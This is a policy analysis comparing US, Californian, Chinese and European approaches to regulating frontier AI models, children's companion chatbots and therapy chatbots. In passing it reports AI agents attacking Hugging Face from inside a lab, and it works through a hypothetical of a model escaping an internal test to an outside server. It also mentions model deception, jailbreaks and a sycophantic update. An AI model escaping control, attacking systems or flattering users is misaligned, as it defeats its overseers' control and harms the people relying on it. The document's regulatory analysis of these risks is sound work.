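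They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills. That seems right overall, though MONITOR is stricter on release because a company needs approval first. SAFE does more about danger inside the laboratory, where OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. It also needs a much larger public workforce. Five evaluators at each of six companies, at $300,000 a person, would cost $9 million a year, and CAISI's total budget is $10 million.

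| Plan | Which models | Who tests | When | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | The developer | By release | The public, with redactions | No official in advance |
| FRONTIER, July text | Above 10²⁶ operations | The developer; outsiders check the larger ones | By release, plus regular audits | The public, with redactions; Commerce can see more | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
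| Senate talks, September | The most advanced | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | The government, subject to a federal court |
| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models | Government and outside groups | Continuously | The public learns of risks and safeguards | Unsettled |
| SAFE | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release | The government, at least | Commerce Secretary |
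| MONITOR | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Before release | The regulator, at least | The regulator, by withholding approval |

SAFE's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, they would start in January 2029. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER's July text might be no faster on its most important requirement, that companies hire a verifier. The department would have six months to write rules for verifiers. If it then took three months to license the first one, companies could wait another year before hiring it. With the same signing date, that would be the spring of 2029.

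### One model under SB 53, FRONTIER and MONITOR

Suppose a company wants to put a new model into its public chatbot on March 1. The original training took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and later training to improve the model's conversation added 0.2 × 10²⁶. SB 53 and FRONTIER both count later training, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is just over the threshold in each. With 10% less computation, neither would apply. The company earned $600 million last year and $1.2 billion over three years, and has spent $4 billion on AI development in that time. Assume each law is fully in force.

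Under SB 53, the company must already have published a framework. By March 1 it posts its report on the model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It needs no outside audit and no reply from the state, so it launches on March 1.

FRONTIER requires more preparation. The company counts as large but not very large, so it needs a yearly compliance audit and a framework that meets the federal minimum, but no licensed verifier. It must also have a current registration with the Commerce Department and have paid a fee. This is the only place where the July text makes a release depend on paperwork, and the form covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The company publishes its report by March 1 and launches that day unless the Secretary has issued an emergency order.

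If the model is advanced enough for the MONITOR bill to cover it, the company has to get approval before March 1 or postpone the launch. A final version ready on February 1 would reach users in mid-March at the earliest if the evaluation and decision took six weeks. Any correction the evaluator wanted would delay the launch further, and the company could not avoid that delay by publishing a frank report.

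Suppose that on April 10 the company learns that a copy of the model has escaped from an internal test and reached an outside server, without hurting anyone. FRONTIER counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so the company must report it by April 13. SB 53 generally requires a report only if there is actual harm, with an exception for some kinds of deception by a model, so it might not require one here. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified the same gap when it compared the state laws with the June draft.

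The computing threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could eventually be as dangerous as one above that threshold is today. But FRONTIER's July text lets the department raise the threshold, not lower it. A company that expects to be near the threshold could plan its training to stay below it, and Congress would have to pass another law to respond.

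### Prospects after the elections

None of the federal plans has become law, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Schiff introduced MONITOR with a month left, so it seems intended as a starting point for negotiations in the next Congress.

FRONTIER started earliest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Most of what remains of the Great American AI Act is in FRONTIER. Obernolte has not formally supported Trahan's revision, though she says they are still talking.

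SAFE exists as an outline from November 19 and a discussion draft from early December. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

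Democrats will control both houses from January, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. That makes federal standards and compulsory testing more likely to get a hearing. It also makes the Republican-led September deal, which would have overridden state law, less likely to return unchanged. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign the result or Congress override his veto.

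An approval requirement like MONITOR's looks hardest to pass, since Trump's order rejects mandatory preclearance and he has praised self-policing. An emergency power has better prospects, because leading Republicans were already negotiating one in September and the administration has shown with Fable 5 that it wants to be able to stop a model. Companies might prefer a statute that requires written findings to another surprise letter.

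Anthropic's position is less clear than it was in June, when it supported a power to block dangerous releases. In October it was circulating a draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Lawmakers who cite the company's support for blocking powers will need to ask which position it now holds.

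The state laws will take effect on schedule while Congress negotiates. If Congress passes nothing by 2028, Illinois's law will be the first in the United States to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers.

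## Laws and bills on chatbots used by children

Legislators have mostly dealt with chatbots' effects on children in bills separate from those on frontier models. California enacted two laws on companion chatbots within a year, and its governor vetoed a third bill that might have kept most of these products away from minors.

### From disclosure to a vetoed ban

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data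 from the reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). Reporting begins on July 1, 2027.

AB 1064 passed the legislature in the same session. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions might unintentionally prevent minors from using these products at all. He promised to work on a bill that would let young people use AI in a way that was "safe, age-appropriate, and in the best interests of children".

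His worry was reasonable. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation out of ten million is still capable of it, and anyone who knows about jailbreaks can foresee that it will happen. A court might have read the phrase more leniently, but a cautious company would probably have excluded minors rather than risk a strict reading.

In early 2026 Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups criticized the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors paused it. Two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, then built on its framework. Senator Padilla's office reported that SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10 as one of 13 bills, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).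 It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide.

AB 1064 would have banned chatbots capable of harm. Adam's Law (SB 1119) instead requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, so a single failure does not put a company in violation. The enacted text lists 14 things a chatbot should not do with a child, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

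Children's accounts also start with restrictive settings that only a parent can change. The chatbot does not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and the child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. (The rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and 17.)

### What happens before a release

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must do three things before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot:

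1. Assess four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.
2. Document the results and describe its methods, including any public benchmarks and outside experts it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why.
3. Take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found.

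The law sets no minimum number of test conversations and no pass mark. The operator does not have to file or publish the assessment, only a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

An operator must get its first outside audit by 2029, or before launch if it launches later, and another every two years after that. It also needs a new audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives companies a reason not to find increased risk, much like the incentive problem that Figueroa and colleagues describe.

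Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year need no audit. OpenAI will need one, but most makers of dedicated companion apps probably will not. The exemption addresses an industry group's argument that AB 2023 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. It also means that the companies with the smallest safety teams will check themselves for three more years.

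The enacted text contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so the second version should apply. It omits the first version's ban on financial ties between auditor and operator and its requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, presumably because the legislature wanted AB 1405 to govern auditors' conduct. AB 1405 creates a state registry by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors starting that day. The first child safety audits are due the same day, so a company that finishes its audit in December 2028 can use an unregistered auditor.

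Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to add a voice mode in March 2029. In tests with simulated 14-year-olds, the new version encourages disordered eating in 1 in 200 conversations, up from 1 in 2,000. The company records the result and adds a filter. It then needs an audit before launch, though the text is unclear on whether it could avoid one by arguing that the filter has removed the increase in risk. Even if the auditor reports serious failings, the company can launch the next day, weeks before it must send the attorney general a summary of the audit.

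Launching with an inadequate filter would still break the law, because the law requires reasonable mitigation before release. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which is the closest the law comes to a power to stop a release. Public prosecutors could also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If the voice mode affected 20,000 children, the maximum would be $100 million for negligence or $300 million for an intentional violation.

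Families can sue a company over failures in crisis response, default settings and the prevention of harmful conduct, but not for skipping the assessment. They can recover only their actual losses, whereas SB 243 allows at least $1,000 per violation.

### Whether California planned the stages

On a calendar, California's laws look like staged regulation:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
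| January 1, 2027 | Adam's Law starts to require age checks or protections for everyone; SB 243's special rules for minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings and limits on harmful conduct begin; reports under SB 243 start |
| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general must have a system for public complaints about companion chatbots |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits of large operators are due |
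| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

But the legislature took the second step before the first had produced any evidence. Newsom signed Adam's Law almost ten months before the first reports under SB 243 are due, so those reports could not have shown that disclosure and crisis protocols were too weak. No provision of Adam's Law depends on their findings, either. A veto, a paused ballot measure and the Raine family's campaign explain the timing much better than a plan to learn from experience does.

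The legislature also dropped some provisions that would have produced evidence. The April version of AB 2023 would have required risk assessments to take account of data from actual use, required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, and given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. None of these provisions is in SB 1119 as enacted. The law still includes a public complaint system and requires operators to accept reports from third parties. Both are useful, but neither is linked to any stricter rule.

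So the sequence resembles staged regulation mostly by political accident. That does not make Adam's Law a mistake, because legislators did not need a year of data to act against encouragement of self-harm. They would need that data to know whether a two-hour limit helps, and the law does not assign anyone to study this.

Poor coordination between the two laws also appears to have left a six-month gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's provisions for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements start on July 1. Until then, on a literal reading, neither law requires break reminders or measures against sexually explicit material for minors. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force, as does its general rule against misleading users into thinking they are talking to a human. Companies could apparently remove the lapsed protections during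 the gap, but they are unlikely to do so.

### The federal bills

The GUARD Act would keep minors from using AI companions. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee reported on May 11, 2026, included in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), would require every user of an AI companion to have an account and prove that they are an adult. They could show identification, rely on a bank or phone account whose provider had already checked it, or use another commercially reasonable method. Existing accounts would be frozen when the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, until their owners proved they were adults. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000.

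The committee narrowed the bill considerably. The original version required age checks for nearly all general chatbots, so an adult would have needed to prove their age to get help with a spreadsheet. It also made it an offense for a company to offer a chatbot that it knew posed a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct. Under the amended version, the company commits an offense only if the chatbot engages in the conduct and the company knows this or recklessly disregards it. California made a similar change when it replaced AB 1064's ban on chatbots capable of harmful conduct with a duty to take reasonable measures.

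The SAFE KIDS Act would let children use chatbots but regulate the product. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff unveiled it on June 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* would require a risk assessment before children get access, before any materially different feature or version reaches them, and once a year. Much of its wording matches the April text of AB 2023, including the duty to consider data from actual use. Companies would also have to publish the risks they found, which Adam's Law does not require.

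The bill also keeps the idea of access for researchers. They would have to show the Federal Trade Commission that their work served the public interest and concerned children's safety, and commit to ethical and data protection standards. Those with relevant expertise would not need a university post. Access for researchers may be the bill's most valuable difference from California's law, given how few trials have studied minors.

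Other senators put more responsibility on parents. The CHATBOT Act relies on parental controls. A bill that Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July would also ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Parental controls let families make different choices for different children, but they do little for a teenager whose parents are uninterested or don't know about the account.

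The House has passed only a mild requirement, that chatbots disclose they are AI. It is part of the KIDS Act, an online safety package that passed by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. A coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, some of them covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these bills has become law, nor has Senator Ed Markey's S. 4199, and all of them expire with the present Congress on January 3.

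### Chatbots as products and as toys

Some state bills would change who pays for harm instead of prescribing how a chatbot should behave. They would declare chatbots to be products, so a family could sue for defective design without first having to establish that a chatbot is a product, a question OpenAI is now arguing in a Florida court. These bills need no age checks and could protect adults too. A family would still have to prove that the design caused the injury, and the company could still argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot says.

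California took the opposite approach to toys. Senator Padilla's SB 867, which Newsom also signed on September 10, bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The bill defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The committee analysis cites toys that gave children tips on finding knives and matches at home.

Senator Steve Padilla wanted the four-year moratorium to allow time for safety regulations, according to his office's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*. But the enacted law does not require anyone to write them. It expires on January 1, 2031, after which companies can sell chatbot toys in California even if nobody has worked out how to make them safe. Children lose little from the ban, since they have plenty of other toys, but the state could waste the four years by not writing the regulations.

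### Finding out who is a child

A company can apply separate rules to children only if it knows which users are children. SB 243 protected only users whom the operator already knew to be minors, which gave companies a reason not to ask users' ages. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the children's protections.

For apps, the law relies on a signal from the user's phone. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California statute requires operating systems to collect a user's age when an account is set up and pass on one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The signal is convenient and reveals little about the user, but it may be wrong if a child uses a phone that a parent set up for their own use.

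A web browser may not provide such a signal, in which case the operator has to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general proposed regulations in May. The proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not a user's own statement. Colorado, which requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, has drafted rules that largely accept the same methods.

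Age estimates will be wrong for many people. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users and 1 million minors, and its estimator mistakes 5% of the adults for minors and 10% of the minors for adults. Then 500,000 adults get children's settings until they prove their age, and 100,000 minors get none of the protections. More than a third of the people the system treats as minors are adults. A stricter estimator would catch more minors but also inconvenience more adults.

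A user's age does not show what a chatbot is for, because people also use general assistants for companionship. With some exceptions, Adam's Law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose products. The GUARD Act's definition is based instead on behavior, and includes chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction while responding to users' emotional disclosures.

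That wording could create a problem for ChatGPT. A girl who asks for help with algebra might then mention that her boyfriend has left her, which is an emotional disclosure. If the chatbot replies sympathetically, it might count as an "AI companion". A company could accept that risk, train the chatbot to change the subject, or exclude minors entirely. A court might well decide that one kind reply does not simulate a relationship, but with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, many companies would not want to take the chance. The SAFE KIDS Act avoids this problem by covering nearly all general chatbots, whatever people use them for.

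### Privacy, information and lost benefits

Privacy advocates object that age verification could force people to disclose more personal information. The risk is greater for chatbots than for most websites, because an identity document could link a person's name to conversations about illness or sex. The GUARD and SAFE KIDS Acts limit how long companies may keep the data and forbid them to share or sell it. Those rules reduce the risk, but some data could still be stolen. California's approach is better because a company that does not want to know anyone's age can give every user the children's version.

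A two-hour daily limit meant to protect children would then also apply to adults. In CalChamber's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), trade groups objected that duties in an earlier draft applied to adult users. The final law confines most duties to operators that admit children, but an adult who refuses to prove their age may still get a chatbot designed for a twelve-year-old.

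Minors could lose access to information and help. A teenager whose parents are the problem cannot easily ask them to link an account, and without a linked account the default settings stay fixed. The law does let chatbots give age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, and an operator need not alert a parent to an imminent suicide risk if the alert could seriously endanger the child. But the one-hour limit has no exception for a conversation about suicide. An operator could presumably show a crisis number before ending the session, though a child who has finally started talking may not call it.

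The time limits could also interfere with homework. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, working on an essay with it for two hours would use up the day's allowance. Supporters can reply that a parent can raise the limit in a few minutes, but the law sets the same limit for schoolwork as for companionship, where the case for a limit is stronger.

The largest loss might come from companies that exclude children rather than meet the requirements for serving them. Under Adam's Law, an operator that excludes minors avoids the risk assessments, default settings and audits. It only has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so, which a small company with few teenage customers may find much cheaper. Many supporters would welcome minors being shut out of companion apps. But if minors were also shut out of general assistants, California would end up close to the ban that Newsom said he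 was trying to avoid.

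## Approval before release in medicine and in other countries

California lets a company launch a children's chatbot without official permission. But American law requires permission before many medical devices can be sold, and China requires it for chatbots open to the public. Both systems give some evidence of how companies and officials behave when a product needs approval.

### Which chatbots count as medical devices

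The FDA generally treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, a rule that Bernstein wants to change. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) applies the same test to chatbots. A new kind of device normally needs FDA authorization before sale. The three main routes are 510(k) clearance for a device much like one already on the market, the De Novo process for a novel device of low or moderate risk, and full premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

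In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the FDA's medical device rules. The FDA also chooses not to enforce those rules against some other low-risk wellness products. It updated its wellness policy in January 2026, mainly for wearable sensors, but did not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026).

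Whether a chatbot needs authorization therefore depends more on what its maker intends it for than on what it says to users. If two companies offer the same model with the same interface, the one that advertises a treatment for depression needs authorization, probably with a clinical trial, while the one that advertises companionship on a hard day can launch without it. European law has a similar rule. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when sold with ice cream but a medical device if the maker intends doctors to press down tongues with it.

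The rule sensibly spares health regulators from having to approve notebooks just because people feel better after writing a diary. But it works badly when a company knows that many customers use its product as a therapist. Scholars affiliated with Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute for AI research, told the FDA that some companies keep their chatbots in a legal gray zone by calling them wellness products or adding a disclaimer against medical use.

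Marsfeldt and colleagues report that, in September 2024, none of 1,055 customized generative health chatbots had approval as a medical device in the European Union, the United States or Australia. Of these chatbots, 59% were presented as medical experts, often with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description. The lack of approval did not make all 1,055 illegal, since a chatbot that gives only general information may not need it.

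The situation in the United States has hardly changed. According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from an app maker, the FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

### Woebot and its unregulated rivals

Woebot was an early therapy chatbot that interpreted what people typed with language software and guided them through cognitive behavioral therapy with simple rules. It once operated in more than 120 countries. Its maker closed the app in 2025 while seeking FDA approval. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the closure to the FDA not having worked out how to regulate such a system and to competition from chatbots built on large language models whose makers did not seek approval.

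An evaluator could have examined Woebot's simple rules far more thoroughly than anyone can examine ChatGPT. But Woebot's maker, which had invited scrutiny, left the market, and its users could turn to products that no health regulator had reviewed. If a product faces strict review only when its maker claims a medical benefit, the easiest response is to drop the claim and offer the public the same kind of conversation with less evidence to support it.

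One closure cannot show how much of the trouble came from the FDA. Cooper and colleagues add that most companies that had earlier sought approval for mental health tools without AI, such as video games for people with ADHD, went bankrupt during the process or soon after. Some of them may have failed for lack of income, since approval does not guarantee that anyone will pay for a product. The head of Kintsugi, a company that screens voices for depression, told the FDA in 2025 that start-ups struggled with both slow reviews and uncertain payment from insurers.

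Stanford HAI's scholars would require companies to designate separate therapy versions of their chatbots, with stricter safety requirements. That would give regulators a clear product to examine. But if the ordinary version remained free and discussed suicide just as readily, many people would keep using it. A consumer chatbot law should therefore not depend on what the company claims. Adam's Law instead applies based on what a chatbot can do.

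### The FDA's advisers consider an AI therapist

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The FDA's formal questions to the committee were therefore about a product that hardly anyone used rather than the tools used by millions.

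The FDA described an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee saw real benefits, especially for patients in rural areas, but wanted a lot of evidence. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records this advice:

- A clinician should evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot, and the two should agree on a plan in case the symptoms get worse.
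- Trials should enroll people who resemble real patients. A waiting list may not be an ideal comparison group. (The Therabot trial used one.)
- After release, the maker should go on collecting the same kinds of evidence and make information about the patient's use available to the prescriber.
- The label should explain that the chatbot is not a human therapist, warn against overuse and describe how the maker established that it works.

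The FDA then made the imaginary product riskier in steps. First it would be sold without a prescription, then it would diagnose depression by itself, and finally it would treat several conditions related to sadness in people who had never seen a clinician. The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children, it wanted devices developed separately for each age group.

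The last version of the product is close to what people already do with ChatGPT. If a company called that use a treatment, the committee would want long independent trials. OpenAI can offer much the same conversation without such trials because it does not sell ChatGPT as therapy.

Some speakers at the public hearing doubted that the FDA could review such products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with the agency's resources. She also rejected the distinction between wellness and medicine, because a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use the FDA's authorization to defend themselves against people their products had harmed. But a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the Ash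 app, argued that wellness chatbots could remain low risk under existing guidance.

Two MIT speakers made a more practical suggestion, that companies provide a connection through which outsiders could test their chatbots. A few weeks later, Stanford HAI's scholars explained that the choice of connection matters because researchers usually test a version meant for software developers, while users get one with memory, selectable personalities and frequent updates. A good score for the developers' version may therefore be weak evidence about the chatbot a patient uses.

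### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA already has a partial answer to constant updates, called a predetermined change control plan. When a device maker applies for authorization, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will build and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

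Suppose a therapy chatbot's plan lets the company retrain the filter that detects suicidal users. In testing, the retrained filter must flag at least 980 of 1,000 conversations with suicidal users and no more than 50 of 1,000 conversations with other users.

1. In March, a retrained filter catches 985 and wrongly flags 30. The company records the results and switches it on that day.
2. In June, another version catches only 975. The company cannot release it under the plan.
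3. In September, the company wants to offer the chatbot to 16-year-olds. The plan covers only adults, so it needs a new application.

A clause like this in the Future of Life Institute's draft would let a company make many fixes the same day, if it had foreseen that kind of fix.

However, the plan protects users only as well as its tests do. If OpenAI had had a plan in April 2025 with only the tests it was then running, the sycophantic GPT-4o update might have passed.

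Many health apps also depend on a model that another company controls, so the app can change when that company changes the model. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA raised the idea of "master files" for such models. Suppliers can already use a master file to give the agency confidential information without showing it to the device maker. A model developer would still need a reason to cooperate, and a small therapy app may not be an important enough customer.

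### The FDA experiments with later approval

Moen's tracker omits that discussion paper and incorrectly lists no public follow-up to the November meeting. In January 2026, the FDA also began taking applications for TEMPO, a pilot program it had linked to a new Medicare payment scheme.

Under TEMPO, selected companies can offer certain unauthorized devices to patients under a clinician's supervision while collecting data. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the agency expects to choose up to about ten American-based manufacturers in each of four areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible. The companies should eventually apply for authorization, using what they have learned.

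In August the FDA admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, bringing the number of participants to four, MedTech Dive reported. Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone, with a clinician overseeing it. SonderMind offers an app for use alongside therapy or medication, but not by people who are suicidal or psychotic.

So the FDA, which supporters of approval often cite, is trying something close to staged regulation. It lets a few patients use a product and watches the results before deciding whether to authorize it. That seems a good way to learn about a new kind of therapy. However, companies may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is worrying because patients need those protections most when nobody yet knows how well a device works.

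The discussion paper takes the same idea further by considering a "competency-based" review modeled on how doctors are trained and licensed. A chatbot would first take standard written tests. The maker would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real cases without letting its answers affect care. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

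Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the last change will come easily. The FDA has long had guidance that allows such an exchange, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to make one. Some of the monitoring might also need new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not change policy.

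The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). It had first asked its advisers about generative AI in November 2024, and it took 21 months to publish a paper made up mostly of questions. A new agency for consumer chatbots could be just as slow, so a law that requires its approval should specify what happens if the agency's standards are late.

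### Filing before launch in China

China has applied a form of approval to ordinary chatbots since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Legally, this is a filing, but it works like approval because the regulator can reject it.

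The usual sequence is:

1. The company checks its training data and prepares a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It assesses the service against a technical standard, either by itself or with an outside tester.
3. It sends the provincial internet regulator its assessment, user agreement, data-labeling rules, keywords and test questions.
4. Provincial officials examine the documents and try out the service. They then send the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, for another review.
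5. If the national regulator accepts the filing, the company gets a filing number and can open the service to the public.

An app that only connects to a model already on file can usually go through a lighter local registration.

The technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks. The first group is political and includes inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image. Other risks include discrimination, privacy violations, harm to physical or mental health, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

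For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by blocking every political topic, and the chatbot has to give answers to these questions that officials will accept.

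These tests are poor at finding rare failures. A fault that occurs in one out of 100,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 random questions. A pass mark of 90% would also be very lenient for conversations with suicidal teenagers. The standard is better suited to checking whether a chatbot usually answers predictable questions safely.

Chinese regulators have nonetheless approved many chatbots. They accepted 238 services in 2024, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and companies commonly plan for a wait of several months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the whole public until August 31, when the first group of services got permission. Some of that wait came before the Interim Measures were in force.

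The system has not prevented a competitive industry. DeepSeek, whose chatbot topped American app charts in January 2025, developed under it. But nobody knows how many companies gave up or made their products duller to win approval. DeepSeek's success also depended on talent and money that another country might not have.

China's approval speed is not directly comparable with the FDA's, because China mostly tests written answers, whereas the FDA asks for evidence that a device is safe and helps patients. Approval can be fairly quick if the test is narrow and cheap to run. A country that wanted proof that a companion chatbot does not displace friendships could not expect approvals as fast as China's.

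In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed further rules for services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require:

- a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
- a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly talks about suicide or self-harm;
- a guardian's consent before a minor uses emotional companionship;
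- a security assessment at launch, after a major change, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The last item combines approval with staged regulation, because a service would be assessed again as it grew. Having a human take over goes further than the crisis referrals in California's law. But it would be expensive at scale, and people might hide suicidal thoughts if they feared that a stranger would join the conversation.

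China also uses its approval system to control speech, as opponents of licensing fear the United States would. A company that must submit its list of blocked keywords would find it hard to refuse an official who suggests adding another. The same review covers both real safety problems and criticism of the government, so outsiders cannot easily tell which one delayed a product.

China's example shows how easily an office with power over releases can add political requirements if no court restrains it, so a democratic country would need safeguards like the four that Mark and Scher list. The example does not show that approval leads to censorship, since China censored newspapers and websites long before it had chatbots.

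### Checks in Europe and the gap in British law

Under the European Union's AI Act, most chatbots can launch without official testing or approval. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the Act bans certain harmful forms of manipulation. Stricter rules apply if a chatbot does a job that the Act considers high-risk, such as screening job applicants, or if it qualifies as a medical device above the lowest class.

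Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that makers of medical software can certify products in the lowest class themselves. For higher classes, the evidence must be reviewed by a notified body, an organization that a government has designated to examine products. Software that treats patients automatically without clinical oversight belongs in the highest class, which requires a full audit.

A small design choice can determine whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. A chatbot that gives stroke survivors general information will probably fall outside medical device law, but it may be covered if it tailors advice to the patient. A cautious company might therefore leave out the personal advice, which could be the most useful part.

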